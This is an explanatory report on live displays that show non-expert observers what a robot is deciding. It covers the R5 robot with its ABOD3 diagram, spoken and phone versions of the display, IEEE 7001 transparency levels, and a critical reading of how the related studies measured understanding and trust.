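# Live displays of robot decision-making for non-expert observers

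## What a live display of a robot's decisions is, and how its effect is measured

A live display of a robot's decisions is a picture, text or sound that conveys the robot's state, reasons or intentions while it acts. It may be a diagram on a tablet, graphics overlaid on a phone's camera view, or a voice. The robot may run on a short set of hand-written rules or on a large neural network. This report covers displays for lay observers, meaning people without training in robotics or AI who watch a robot or have to use one. Researchers in robotics and interface design want to know whether such displays help these people understand the robot more accurately.

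A hospital visitor who meets an unfamiliar robot, with no manual and nobody to ask, has to guess what it is doing. In *What Does the Robot Think?*, Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson (2016) showed people a video of a small robot roaming a pen, avoiding obstacles and occasionally checking for the heat of a human body. One viewer suspected that it was making a 3D map and might then throw something into a bucket. Another thought it was aiming for a black spot in a picture. Both viewers had science or engineering degrees and saw a live display of the robot's plan next to the video, so a display does not guarantee that viewers will understand what a robot is doing.

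The visitor's guess is the start of a mental model, which is a person's working idea of what a system can do, what its goals are and how it will behave. People form such models whether or not anyone helps them. Wortham and colleagues point out that the human ability to read others developed among people and animals, and that the assumptions behind it may not hold for a machine. They conclude that designers have to make the machine readable.

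### What sets it apart, and what it can show

A live display reports a robot's decisions as it moves, so the viewer can match each report to the movement but has to watch both. A manual describes in advance how the robot behaves in general. An explanation given afterwards covers one past action, and someone first has to notice something to ask about.

A live display is harder to distinguish from a programmer's debugging tool, because both can draw on the same data. In *Designing and implementing transparency for real time inspection of autonomous robots*, Theodorou, Wortham and Bryson (2017) describe one plan editor that can be used for both purposes. The two differ in how much of the data they show. Developers need raw sensor readings to calibrate the sensors. But in a field study by Tullio and colleagues, which Theodorou and colleagues cite, people without a technical background neither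 understood nor retained such information, though they could grasp basic ideas of machine learning. A robot with a reactive plan (a stored set of prioritised goals with conditions, from which it picks its next action as its senses change) may also call on parts of that plan thousands of times a minute, too fast for an observer to follow. A display for lay observers therefore has to leave out most of this activity, and somebody has to choose which parts to show.

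A display can show the robot's current state, its reasons or its intended actions. On the hospital robot, "turning left" would be a state, "wall ahead" a reason, and an arrow on the floor towards the next doorway an intention. The visitor could most easily do without the state, since she can often see it for herself. She can check an intention by waiting a few seconds. A reason is the hardest to check, because several different rules could produce the same left turn, and the designer can only report it if the software records what triggered the action. Intentions can also be hard to display, because a robot that picks one action at a time may have no route or longer plan.

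### The case for showing decisions

Much of the British work on the subject starts from the Principles of Robotics, which the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a public research funder in the United Kingdom, issued in 2011. The fourth principle forbids designs that deceive and so exploit vulnerable users, and adds that "their machine nature should be transparent". This requires only that people know they are dealing with a manufactured thing. Theodorou and colleagues note that, on this wording, even technical documentation on a website could be enough. Users would then have to find the document and understand it.

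Theodorou and colleagues review two other ideas of transparency, both narrower than their own. In one, the system tells people how prone it is to error in a given situation. In a 2003 experiment by Dzindolet and colleagues, people who received extra feedback about an automated system's failures learned when they could rely on it. This is calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches what the system can reliably do. To show why it matters, Theodorou and colleagues use the example of a care robot for the elderly. Patients who fear the robot may refuse to use it and miss their medicine, while those who trust it too much may keep using it after it has broken down.

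The other idea is for the robot to alert people when it behaves unexpectedly, as in a 2006 study by Kim and Hinds. Theodorou and colleagues object that the alert only comes if the robot detects its own abnormal behaviour, which nobody can guarantee, so the designer may only have replaced one black box with another. They concede that it is often easier to recognise that something has gone wrong than to find the cause, and that a robot with a model of its surroundings can flag an improbable sensor reading without a diagnosis.

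Both ideas cover only exceptional moments, but people can also misunderstand a robot when nothing unusual is happening. Theodorou and colleagues therefore propose that users should be able to request, at any time, an accurate account of the robot's capabilities, goals, progress, sensory inputs and reliability, along with any unexpected events. Transparency in this broad sense is the degree to which people can find out what a system is doing, why, and how reliably. A live display is one way to provide it, though a button that produced the same account on request would also satisfy their definition.

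They raise some of the objections to such displays themselves. A companion robot for children may do its job better if the children believe in it, so openness could make it less useful. They answer that such a robot works by exploiting its users' feelings and so disregards the EPSRC principles, but they leave the wider trade-off open. An intruder could also steal any data that a display can retrieve, which matters for a robot with cameras in someone's bedroom.

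### What a standard and the law require

IEEE 7001-2021, a standard from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, is the most detailed attempt to turn transparency into requirements. The final text, *IEEE Standard for Transparency of Autonomous Systems* (Winfield, Watson and colleagues, 2022), appeared in March 2022. An earlier paper on the draft, *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021), explains the design. The standard covers five groups: users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. Each group has its own scale from 0 to 5, and an assessor checks whether the feature that a level requires is present.

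The 2021 paper gives a shortened version of the user scale for robots and leaves the top level undefined. In *Mind The Gap*, Schor, Norval and colleagues (2024) quote the levels from the August 2021 draft and report that the published text did not differ significantly for their purposes.

| Level for users | Robots, in the shortened version of Winfield and colleagues | Draft of August 2021, from Schor and colleagues |
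|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Little or no transparency |
| 1 | A user manual | Accessible information on scenarios and general principles |
| 2 | The manual as an interactive visualisation or simulation | Interactive training material |
| 3 | A "why did you just do that?" function | A brief, immediate explanation of the latest activity |
| 4 | A "what would you do if …?" function | A brief, immediate explanation of activity in a given situation |
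| 5 | Not defined | A continuous explanation that adapts to the user's needs and context |

Continuous explanation is therefore at the top of the user scale. The levels are ordered by how hard they typically are to build, not by how much good they do. A fixed screen that shows everyone the same diagram is continuous but does not adapt to anybody, so on this wording it would fall short of level 5. The user levels are also not cumulative, so a designer may provide level 2 without level 1.

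For the public, level 1 requires that people are unlikely to mistake the system for anything else and that it identifies itself at the start of an interaction. Higher levels add warnings and information about the data it collects. In a worked example about a fictional hospital vacuum cleaner, Winfield and colleagues count something like a live display towards level 1, namely lights and sounds that indicate what the robot is doing at any moment. But a system complies with the standard if it reaches level 1 for a single group, so a robot with a good printed manual and no display can comply.

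Designers seem lukewarm about the upper levels. Of the 40 whom Schor and colleagues surveyed in late 2021, only 10 said they were likely to provide level 5, continuous explanation. But the sample was small, and levels 2 and 3 also got 10 each, so continuous explanation was no less popular than training material.

Other scales define the highest level differently. *Self-Explainability in Self-Adaptive and Self-Organising Systems* (2026), a review, uses six levels. Level 1 requires only an explanation that people can access while the system runs. At level 2, the system itself recognises which behaviour needs explaining and explains it without being asked. None of the existing approaches in the review goes above level 2. A screen that only runs all the time would probably be at level 1.

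The EU AI Act does not require a live display. Article 50 requires providers to ensure that people know they are interacting with an AI system, unless this is obvious. The stricter duties for high-risk systems, which do not apply yet, concern instructions for use, human oversight and output that the organisation using the system can interpret.

### How studies measure success

A display can affect what people know about a robot, what they believe they know, or how much they rely on it. Objective understanding is how accurately a person describes or predicts the system, and subjective understanding is how well they believe they understand it. Gebellí, Garell and colleagues (2025) observe in *Dynamics of Mental Models* that most earlier studies of explainable AI measured only one of the two, and that some used subjective understanding as a proxy for objective understanding.

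Researchers can measure objective understanding by asking people to describe the robot in their own words and marking the answers. In their first experiment with the small robot R5, Wortham and colleagues gave 0 for an inaccurate or missing answer, 1 for a partly accurate one and 2 for an accurate one. Three questions counted towards a total score from 0 to 6: what the robot's task was, why its lights flashed and what the person in the video was doing. The researchers dropped a fourth question, on why the robot stopped periodically, because viewers interpreted it in two ways. Free text can reveal wild misconceptions that no questionnaire would list as options, but the score depends on the questions and the marker's judgement.

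Prediction tasks leave less to judgement. Gebellí and colleagues asked nursing staff who shared a ward with a patrolling robot what it would do in certain situations, such as after it raised an alarm about a closed door. Staff chose from five answers, one of them correct, so guessing would score about 20 per cent, a useful baseline when a study reports a low average. Some of the other questions were about how the robot works, such as how it detects a standing person, and someone could predict its behaviour well and still get those wrong.

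Staff also rated, from 1 to 7, their overall understanding of the robot and their certainty about each answer. The researchers warn against comparing these subjective scores directly with the scores for actual understanding, since they come from different instruments, and compare the trends instead. On that ward, felt understanding could rise while actual understanding did not. *Measuring Transparency in Intelligent Robots* (Angelopoulos, Lacroix and colleagues, 2024) offers a longer questionnaire that covers explainability, legibility, predictability and "meta-understanding". It measures how transparent the robot seems to the viewer.

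A trust score of 6 out of 7 can't be judged good or bad without comparing it with how often the robot succeeds. If the robot is unreliable, lowering trust is a good result for a display. Winfield and colleagues worry that a display could instead raise trust too much, and cite research in which explanation features made people over-confident in a model. Gebellí and colleagues suspect that trust is more closely related to how well people feel they understand the robot, and performance on a shared task to how well they actually understand it, though they did not test this.

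The example of the hospital visitor can show how much results may differ between measures. Suppose the robot carries a tablet with three labels, "Roaming", "Avoiding obstacle" and "Person ahead", and each lights up while its rule runs. Under the "Person ahead" rule, when a heat sensor detects something warm, the robot stops, flashes its lights and waits for the warm thing to move. If nothing moves, the robot drives on. After ten minutes, a researcher hands the visitor a questionnaire.

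- She writes that the robot wanders about, keeps off the walls and signals when it comes across a person. A marker gives her full marks.
- She predicts that it will drive straight past a hot radiator. It stops and flashes its lights at the radiator, so she is wrong.
- She rates her own understanding at 6 out of 7.
- She also gives it 6 out of 7 for trust, and would rely on it to find a patient who had collapsed at night. A patient lying still is just the case in which it drives on.

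A study that used only the free-text question or only the ratings would report a success. If the label had been "Warm object, may be a person", she might have been right about the radiator but rated both herself and the robot lower, and the display would then have been better despite the lower ratings.

### Whether the display is true

A display is faithful if it reports the processing that actually produced the robot's behaviour. The tablet's "Person ahead" label is faithful in its timing, because it lights up exactly when the rule runs. But the designer's word "person" is misleading, because the rule responds to heat.

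Other displays lack faithfulness altogether. A separate program could watch the robot's movements and write a plausible caption for each, with no access to the rules. The captions might well be clearer than the real plan, because they could be written for clarity alone. Winfield and colleagues report that the working group behind IEEE 7001 debated a milder form of this problem. The group was concerned that an explanation put into context is already the system's own interpretation of events and may introduce bias or error. The standard's definition of transparency calls for "honest" information, but a designer can sincerely believe a display is accurate and be wrong. A display can also mislead by leaving out whatever determined the action. Faithfulness is harder to achieve with a neural network, which usually has no labelled rules to highlight, so any words on the screen are a translation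 that somebody has to produce and check.

None of the ratings can detect an unfaithful display, because viewers have nothing to compare it with. Scored accounts can detect one only if the marker knows the true reasons from another source. The marker can read those reasons in a hand-written plan, but nobody has such a record for a large neural network, so researchers instead ask viewers to predict what the system will do next. That test is useful but incomplete, because a caption that names the wrong cause can still lead viewers to correct predictions as long as the wrong cause and the real one occur together.

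## The R5 robot: a plan that lights up as it runs

R5, the robot that viewers suspected of making a 3D map, is a small tracked machine that Robert Wortham designed at the University of Bath. It runs on an Arduino, a cheap hobbyist circuit board, and searches a space for people, as a robot might do after a building collapse. In his popular article *What's that robot thinking?*, Wortham describes everything it does in a few lines. It moves around a room avoiding objects, and when it finds a person it flashes its lights, does "a small wiggle dance" and sets off to look for another. Sometimes it goes to sleep in a corner to save its battery.

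R5's designers wrote its entire plan by hand, so every question about why it did something has a known answer, which a display can take directly from the running program. If viewers still misunderstand the robot, the cause must be the display, the viewers or the questions.

### How a reactive plan picks an action

Early robots such as SRI International's Shakey sensed the world, made a model of it, planned and only then moved. Wortham, Gaudl and Bryson (2019), in *Instinct*, give two reasons why this worked badly outside simple settings. A robot often has to move through its surroundings before it can model them, and they may change faster than it can plan. *Hierarchy and Sequence vs Full Parallelism in Action Selection* adds that the search behind such planning had proved intractable without major changes.

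In the 1990s the roboticist Rodney Brooks and his colleagues went to the other extreme, building robots that had no internal map and responded directly to what they sensed. These robots could cross rough ground on insect-like legs but could not stick to a goal or carry out a long sequence of actions.

In reactive planning, a designer writes the plan in advance, and the robot checks it several times a second to decide which part applies now. Joanna Bryson's version, POSH, borrows from studies of how animals such as sticklebacks and gulls switch between behaviours. Instinct, the planner in R5, is a rewrite of POSH for very small processors. It can fit a plan of up to 255 elements into the Arduino's 8 kilobytes of working memory.

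An Instinct plan has the shape of a tree. At the top are the drives, which are top-level goals, each with a priority and a condition that releases it. Wortham and colleagues write a drive as D = [π, ρ, α, A, v]:

- π is the priority.
- ρ is the releaser, a set of sensor conditions that must hold before the drive can run.
- α is the part of the plan that the drive starts.
- A is a link back to the root of the tree.
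- v limits how often the drive may run, which leaves some cycles free for drives with lower priority.

A drive can start a single action, such as stopping the motors; an action pattern, which is a fixed sequence of actions; or a competence, which is a small plan with its own priorities, conditions and retry limit.

On each cycle the planner gives control to only one drive, the highest-priority one whose releaser holds. Some actions, such as a turn, last longer than a cycle, so they return the status "in progress" and the planner stores its place in the plan. On the next cycle it checks that the conditions still hold and carries on from there, unless a higher-priority drive has taken over. R5 generally ran at eight cycles a second in the experiments, so it could abandon a half-finished turn almost at once. The exception is an action pattern, which works like a reflex. Once it has started,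 the planner temporarily ignores the sensor conditions just above it in the plan.

### The six drives

R5 has infrared sensors at its corners that detect nearby objects, and an ultrasonic rangefinder on a moving head. A passive infrared sensor detects body heat. The robot also measures how far it has travelled and how much current its motors draw. *Improving Robot Transparency* (Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson, 2017) lists the robot's drives from highest to lowest priority.

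| Drive | Release condition | What R5 does |
|---|---|---|
| Sleep | R5 is close to an obstacle and is not confirming a person; the priority starts very low and rises steadily until the drive has run | Shuts down for a fixed time to save the battery |
| Protect Motors | The motor current reaches a threshold, for instance because R5 is stuck | Stops, signals for help and waits |
| Moving So Look | R5 is moving and its head is not scanning | Starts scanning ahead for obstacles |
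| Detect Human | R5 has gone a certain distance since it last confirmed a person, there is an obstacle within a certain range ahead, and the heat sensor responds | Moves about and shows coloured lights, to get the person to move in front of it |
| Emergency Avoid | The corner sensors pick up infrared light reflected from a nearby obstacle | Reverses a little and turns by a fixed angle to the side that seems less blocked |
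| Roam | R5 is not sleeping | Drives around, steers past obstacles, and adjusts its speed and scanning to how close they are |

Sleep is at the top of the list only because its priority can rise that far. The designers made it wait for a nearby obstacle so that R5 would not shut down in the middle of the floor, where someone might trip over it. The lights in Detect Human also have a practical purpose. A person who moves in front of the robot keeps triggering the heat sensor, and R5 counts this as confirmation that it has found a human. A moving animal would have the same effect, and Wortham and colleagues concede that the method is not very accurate.

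### From the plan to the screen

The Instinct planner reports its activity through six callbacks, which are small functions that run whenever a certain kind of event occurs. Five report whether a plan element is executing, has succeeded, has failed, has hit an error or is still in progress. The sixth reports the sensor checks. R5 adds the time in milliseconds to each event and sends it over wifi to a laptop, where a server program replaces the numeric codes with names and saves the result as a record called the transparency feed. Even when every element reports every event, the planner can run at 20 cycles a second, and R5 needed only eight.

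ABOD3, a plan editor by Andreas Theodorou, draws the plan as a tree of labelled boxes. It can read the feed live or replay a saved one in time with a video. A box flashes when the planner calls that element, glows more strongly the more often the planner has called it recently, and dims over a user-set interval when the calls stop (Theodorou 2017, *ABOD3*). Users can also hide branches of the tree. For the experiments, the researchers hid the lower levels and left little more than the six drives, with labels that viewers could read.

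The glow therefore shows how often the planner has used a drive in the last few seconds. Viewers can easily mistake this for how important the drive is. Several boxes can also glow at once, although only one drive was active in each cycle. At eight cycles a second, some blurring is probably unavoidable.

This display is faithful because its feed comes from the planner. The Detect Human box, for example, lights up because the planner has just run that drive. In his article, Wortham argues for building such reporting into a robot's low-level code, "so it has to tell it like it is".

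### A minute in the pen

The minute described below is invented, but it follows the release conditions. The guesses about the room's layout, the bucket and the colours resemble answers that real viewers wrote. The other guesses are only plausible.

| Time | What R5 senses | Drive in control | What lights up | Guess without the display |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | Nothing close ahead | Roam | Roam glows | It is wandering about |
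| 0:03 | It is moving, but its head is still | Moving So Look, then Roam again | Moving So Look flashes, Roam keeps glowing | It is measuring the room |
| 0:12 | The ultrasonic head finds a bucket ahead | Roam, which slows the robot and turns it | Roam keeps glowing | It is interested in the bucket |
| 0:20 | A corner sensor picks up a reflection from the wall | Emergency Avoid | Emergency Avoid flashes, Roam starts to dim | It has bumped into something |
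| 0:30 | Heat, an obstacle ahead, and enough distance since the last person | Detect Human | Detect Human glows | It has found a certain colour |
| 0:42 | Still heat, but too little distance since the last person | Roam | Roam glows, Detect Human dims | It has lost interest in the person |
| 0:52 | A wall close by, and the priority of Sleep has risen far enough | Sleep | Sleep lights up | It has broken down |

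The display is most useful at 0:30 and 0:52, when the label "Detect Human" explains the lights and "Sleep" distinguishes a planned pause from a fault. It hardly helps at 0:12, because "Roam" was already lit and stays lit while the robot steers round the bucket. Someone who suspects that the robot intends to do something with the bucket sees nothing on the screen to contradict this.

At 0:42 a drive does not run because R5 has not gone far enough since the last detection, although the person is still there and still warm. The box dims just as it would if the person had left, so the viewer cannot tell from it why the drive did not run.

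### Two experiments with the display

Wortham and colleagues tested the display twice. In the first study, also described in their 2016 paper, 45 people watched a video of about five minutes online. It combined views from both ends of the pen with one from a camera on the robot. The researchers emailed participants beforehand to ask about their background, then divided them into two similar groups, giving priority to balancing the number of programmers and the mix of men and women. One group of 22 saw only the robot, while the other 23 people saw the same footage with the ABOD3 diagram running in time with it.

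The second study took place over three days at At-Bristol, a science centre in Bristol. Visitors sat beside the pen and watched the real robot for at least three minutes while researchers interacted with it. The visitors then filled in a paper questionnaire and could keep watching as they wrote. A large monitor at the front of the pen showed the live diagram during some periods and was off during others. The results cover 55 adults, 27 of whom saw the diagram.

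In both questionnaires, viewers described the robot in their own words, and the researchers marked these descriptions for accuracy. Viewers also said whether they understood what the robot was trying to do, whether they believed it was thinking, and how intelligent it seemed. Each p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the display had no effect.

| Measure | Video, no display | Video, display | Science centre, no display | Science centre, display |
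|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, out of 6 | 1.86 | 3.39 (p = 0.0065) | 1.89 | 3.52 (p = 0.0013) |
| Share who said they understood the aim | 0.68 | 0.74 (p = 0.673) | 0.50 | 0.89 (p = 0.0011) |
| Share who said it was thinking | 0.36 | 0.65 (p = 0.050) | 0.46 | 0.56 (p = 0.500) |
| Intelligence, from 1 to 5 | 2.64 | 2.74 (not significant) | 2.96 | 3.15 (not significant) |

Accuracy rose by about a point and a half in both studies. This is a large effect, about 0.86 standard deviations in the video study and 0.92 at the science centre. The two settings had different weaknesses but gave similar results, so the gain is unlikely to be an artifact of either setting.

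In the video study, the display barely changed how well people felt they understood the robot, although those who saw it gave much better accounts. About two thirds of those without the display said they understood the robot's aim, but their group averaged less than a third of the available marks. At the science centre, the display raised both people's sense of understanding and their marks. The authors suggest that a robot in the same room may seem more confusing without the display and clearer with it, but they say this needs further study.

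The researchers had expected a view of the robot's workings to make people less inclined to describe it in human terms, but in the video study more people said that it was thinking. They suspect that people regard navigation as easy and so were impressed by the number of steps on the screen. Alternatively, viewers may have found "thinking" a fair word for a machine choosing between goals, as the diagram showed, without necessarily believing that R5 had a mind. The finding is weak because its p-value is exactly at the usual threshold, it was one of several outcomes, and the science centre showed only a small, non-significant difference in the same direction.

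*AI Governance Through a Transparency Lens*, a thesis about ABOD3 and its phone version, reports that across three studies people with live information saw the robots as less human-like and adjusted their trust. The R5 results do not support either claim. Neither R5 experiment measured trust in the robot directly. The closest questions were whether viewers would be happy to be the person in the pen and whether they would want the robot at home, but Wortham and colleagues report no results for these.

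Viewers of the video reported little emotion beyond curiosity. At the science centre, 12 of the 27 people with the display said they were happy and 10 said they were excited. Among the 28 people without the display, five said they were happy and five said they were excited. The overall difference in reported emotion fell just short of significance (p = 0.0622). The researchers wonder whether people simply enjoyed having the robot explained to them.

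### How strong the evidence is

The most serious doubt is about what the accuracy score measures. Viewers had to say what the robot's task was and why its lights flashed, but the display had a box labelled "Detect Human" that lit up whenever the lights flashed, so they could earn marks by copying the label. The information in the label is still useful, and the group without the display often lacked it. But copying it doesn't require a mental model that could predict what R5 does next, and neither questionnaire tested prediction.

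The researchers could have separated the effect of the words from the effect of seeing them highlighted in time with the robot by giving a third group of viewers a printed list of the six drives. Without such a group, the experiments show only that this display is better than no information, not that it has to be live.

One researcher marked the answers without knowing who wrote them or which group the writer was in. This guarded against favouring the display group, though an answer that used words from the screen could have revealed the writer's group. A second marker would have shown how far the scores depended on one person's judgement of "partially accurate".

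At the science centre, the researchers could not match the groups in advance because a visitor's group depended on whether the monitor was on at the time. The display group was younger, with a mean age of 40 compared with 48, and nine of its members had a degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, compared with five in the other group. The researchers at the pen could also see whether the monitor was on, and may have behaved a little differently as a result. The video study avoids that problem because both groups saw the same recording, but 41 of its 45 participants had a degree and 14 were programmers. Theodorou and colleagues conclude that ABOD3 helps users "regardless of their demographic background", but a sample of 45 mostly graduate viewers is not enough to establish that.

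Wortham's 2018 doctoral thesis, *Using Other Minds*, partly fills that gap. He recruited larger samples through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and reports that a visual or spoken account of the robot's processing significantly improved accuracy across a diverse, international group. He also reports that accuracy did not exceed 59 per cent in any of his experiments.

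That ceiling is low for such a simple robot. The groups that saw the display averaged 56 per cent in the video study and 59 per cent at the science centre. Their scores varied far more than those of the groups without it, with standard deviations of 2.08 and 2.10 against about 1.4. If equal numbers of people had scored each mark from 0 to 6, the standard deviation would have been 2.0. Some viewers must have understood R5 almost completely while others learned next to nothing from the diagram, so the average gain of a point and a half describes neither kind of viewer well.

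It is less certain which group made the wildest guesses. In their 2016 paper, Wortham and colleagues attribute them to people who had the display, but Wortham's popular article links the guesses about the bucket and an abstract picture on the wall to the 22 people who watched without it. Both groups may have made such guesses, since he writes that several people mentioned the bucket. But if the 2016 paper is right, some people watched "Roam" and "Detect Human" light up for five minutes and still decided that the robot was working on a picture. The camera on the robot may have encouraged them. It supplied one of the three views in the video, but R5 did not use it and could not see pictures.

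Viewers also tended to miss the Sleep drive. ABOD3 highlighted it each time R5 stood still with its lights off, yet only one display viewer in the video study identified it. This was partly because some viewers thought the ambiguous question that the researchers dropped was about the short stops for scanning. For the science centre, the researchers reworded it to ask about the times when all the lights go out, and six of 55 people answered correctly. Visitors who watched for only a few minutes may have seen few such pauses, and the researchers do not say how many of the six had the display. Even so, about half of the visitors had the right word on the screen, and most of them cannot have connected it to the lights going out.

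The papers also contain some slips in the numbers:

- The 2016 paper gives the effect size for accuracy as d = 0.53, but the printed means and standard deviations give about 0.86. For rated intelligence it gives 0.29, where the printed figures give about 0.10.
- The 2017 paper writes t(55) for the main results at the science centre. Two groups with 55 people in total allow 53 degrees of freedom, and the authors use 53 when they compare emotions. The correction does not change the conclusions.
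- The 2017 paper gives accuracy at the science centre on a scale from 0 to 6, the maximum for three questions. But the authors say that they included the reworded question about stopping, and four questions would allow 8 marks.

Only the last slip could affect how good the result looks. A score of 3.52 would be 44 per cent if the maximum were 8. Wortham's thesis gives 59 per cent, which matches a maximum of 6, so he evidently used 6. The gap between the groups remains whichever maximum is used.

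### What the diagram leaves out

R5 is close to an ideal case for a live display because it has six top-level goals and a planner that records its own steps. Even so, the diagram omits much of what determined the robot's behaviour.

The diagram leaves out the sensor values. A viewer sees that Emergency Avoid ran, but not which corner sensor responded or how strongly. ABOD3 can display sense information, and the planner sends it, but the researchers showed only the top of the plan for clarity. As a result, "Detect Human" also appeared as one step, although it is a fairly complex routine of movements and lights. That label is too specific, like "Person ahead" on the hospital robot's tablet, because R5 would also perform its dance for a dog.

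Even with the hidden branches restored, the display would omit some of the robot's decision-making, because the planner reports only on the elements of its plan. For example, an action in the plan may simply tell the robot to turn towards the clearest path, while separate code below the plan compares the directions and picks one. Wortham and colleagues stress that this design method allows considerable complexity in such code. A complete transparency feed would record that the turn succeeded, but not how the robot chose the direction.

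The diagram also doesn't give the reasons for the priorities, so a viewer can't use it to judge whether the order is a good one. For example, Detect Human ranks above Emergency Avoid, so the robot may show coloured lights when a warm obstacle is near its corner, whereas a cold one would make it reverse. Priorities can also change. Sleep's priority rises with time, and the release notes for the planner's source code (Wortham, 2016) list a function that changes a drive's priority while the plan is running. A viewer who had learned the order from a diagram could then be wrong about which drive will take priority.

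In his popular article, Wortham hopes that with transparent enough robots "we won't need to trust them", because we will always know what they are doing. But even a viewer who understood every box would have to trust that the program is correct. While Wortham and his colleagues were developing the plan, R5 sometimes hit obstacles it should have avoided. They could not easily reproduce the fault, and they could not explain it by watching the robot. They found the cause, an interaction between two drives, by following the live trace as the fault occurred.

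Here the display succeeded as a debugging tool, which is still a common purpose for such software. *A Graphical Interface for Visualising and Debugging MASPY Agents*, for example, is a workshop paper about another kind of hand-written agent program. But the people who traced R5's fault had written the plan and knew what it was supposed to do. A visitor at the science centre would have seen the robot drive into the wall while a few boxes lit up, all of them accurately.

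## The same idea by voice, by phone and in an animal-like robot

Visitors to the science centre could see R5's plan only because the researchers had put a large monitor by the pen. A robot in a home or a hospital corridor would seldom have one. The transparency feed is a stream of text, though, so other programs can present it in other forms. The group at Bath tried a voice and a phone app, and a group in Sheffield built a more elaborate diagram for a robot shaped like a small animal.

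### Speaking the plan aloud

In the World Economic Forum (2016) version of his popular article, Wortham imagined a robot butler that would show or tell its owner what was going on in its "brain". The owner could turn the reports down as the robot's tasks became familiar. In *The Muttering Robot*, Wortham and Rogers (2017) tested speech for situations where a screen is impractical or impossible. Their robot speaks as its planner selects behaviours, so its words come from the same source as the flashing boxes in ABOD3.

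The planner produces reports much faster than the robot can speak them. Suppose R5 takes two seconds to back away from a wall. At eight cycles a second, the planner runs 16 cycles in that time, and each can produce several reports. Saying "avoiding an obstacle" once takes more than a second, so if the robot spoke every report in turn, it would still be describing the wall long after it had moved away.

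A speech program therefore has to discard nearly all of the feed. A simple rule would be to speak only when a different drive takes over, and never to repeat a phrase within ten seconds. Without the limit on repeats, the program might keep alternating between "looking" and "roaming", because Moving So Look keeps interrupting Roam. But the limit would also cause long silences, during which a listener could not tell whether the robot was still doing the last thing it had announced. The diagram avoids this problem because a box stays lit while its drive is running.

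Wortham and Rogers found that people who heard the robot speak understood it significantly better. They call the gain comparable to the one from the visual display, which was about 1.5 points out of 6. They seem to be comparing it with the earlier display experiments rather than with a group that saw the diagram in the same study, so they could easily have missed small differences between speech and the diagram. A book chapter, *Transparency using audio* (2020), reports the finding in almost the same words and is probably not an independent test. Speech cannot have done much better than the diagram did at the science centre, where accuracy had already reached the 59 per cent ceiling in Wortham's thesis.

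Speech and the diagram differed more in their effect on how well people felt they understood the robot. The diagram had hardly changed this in the video study, but Wortham reports that people who watched a talking robot on video were much more confident that they understood it. If accuracy rose by about the same amount in both cases, the voice raised confidence more for the same gain in knowledge. Wortham wonders whether talking robots might deceive us more easily than silent ones. A less troubling explanation is that a voice is much harder to miss than a box lighting up, so more of the listeners may have had something to base their answer on.

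The voice had no significant effect on people's emotions, though it may have made them feel slightly more positive. It lets people keep their eyes on the robot, and it works for someone who cannot see a screen. But it can convey only one thing at a time. The diagram shows all six drives at once, including the idle ones, so a viewer who has never seen R5 sleep can still learn that it does. A listener learns this only if the robot announces it. Everyone nearby hears the voice too, which would be a nuisance on a hospital ward at night.

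### The plan on a phone

In *Robots That Make Sense*, Rotsidis, Theodorou and Wortham (2019) moved the diagram to Android phones. Their app, ABOD3-AR, uses augmented reality, which here means laying computer graphics over the phone's camera view. They had considered running ABOD3 on robots' built-in screens, but each type of robot would have needed its own version, and some robots have no screen.

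R5's feed again goes to a server, which now removes the low-level events and passes the rest to every connected phone, so several people can watch the same robot. The user marks the robot on the phone's screen with a yellow rectangle. A tracking program then searches each new camera frame near the robot's last position, and the app draws the plan beside the robot. The developers tried a tracker that kept learning how its target looked, but it used so much memory that the app crashed on older phones. They chose a lighter one that stores a single description of the target and works on small greyscale images.

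A phone screen has room for only the top of the plan. The app lists the drives in order of priority, with a number beside each, and lights them up as ABOD3 does. A fixed priority number would be wrong for the Sleep drive, however. When the user taps a drive, the app opens the part of the plan below it and hides the other drives. Experts can also view the text that the server sends.

Unlike the monitor, the app can also put labels on the wrong object. The labels come from the robot's planner, but the phone has to work out from its camera where to put them. R5's pen contained a plastic duck, and if the tracker drifted onto it, the labels would still describe R5's plan accurately but would appear on the duck. Rotsidis and colleagues found the tracking robust, but they tested it only informally in the lab.

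They tested the app over five days in an open public space at the University of Bath. Forty-five people, most without a science or engineering background, watched R5 for at least three minutes, some with the app and some without. Participants then rated the robot from 1 to 5 between pairs of opposites, such as "dead" and "alive", from Godspeed, a standard robotics questionnaire. Later that year, Rotsidis, Wortham and colleagues reported the study again in a longer conference paper, which adds yes-or-no questions about thinking, safety and trust.

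| Measure | Without the app | With the app | Printed p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dead (1) to alive (5) | 2.39 | 3.27 | 0.01 |
| Stagnant to lively | 3.30 | 4.14 | 0.02 |
| Unfriendly to friendly | 3.17 | 3.77 | 0.041 |
| Unintelligent to intelligent | 3.17 | 3.14 | 0.922 |
| Would trust a robot like this at home | 11 of 20 | 17 of 20 | 0.038 |
| Said that the robot was thinking | 11 of 21 | 10 of 20 | 0.879 |
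| Would feel safe interacting with it | 19 of 20 | 20 of 21 | 1 |

The main hypothesis was that people with the app would form more accurate mental models, but the study cannot confirm this. Participants wrote down what they thought the robot was doing, as in the earlier R5 experiments. However, the conference paper gives no scores for these answers. It prints seven randomly picked answers from each group and concludes that the app produces a "significantly better understanding". Two of the seven from app users mention detecting humans, and none of the others do. These two users could have taken this from the label "Detect Human", and one of them adds that the robot can understand animals. The paper also doesn't report how well people felt they understood R5.

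The ratings do suggest that the app changed how the robot came across. The authors think R5 seems more lively because the plan keeps lighting up even when the robot stands still to save its battery. Any flashing graphics might have had that effect, and the study had no group that saw meaningless ones. With at least eleven ratings to compare, one could also easily differ by chance. Only the difference for "lively" remains statistically significant after a strict correction for this.

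The paper's chi-squared test on trust gives p = 0.038, but Fisher's exact test, which is more cautious for such small groups, gives about 0.08, so the evidence for greater trust is weaker than reported. The trust question also didn't specify a job for R5 to do at home, so it is unclear whether the extra trust was justified. The authors suggest that app users worried less about privacy because they could see that R5 had no recording equipment. But the plan on the phone lists the robot's drives, not its hardware, and one app user wrote that the robot was occasionally taking pictures.

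Nearly everyone in both groups felt safe, so the app could hardly have made people feel safer. About half of each group said that R5 was thinking, so the borderline increase in the R5 video study did not recur.

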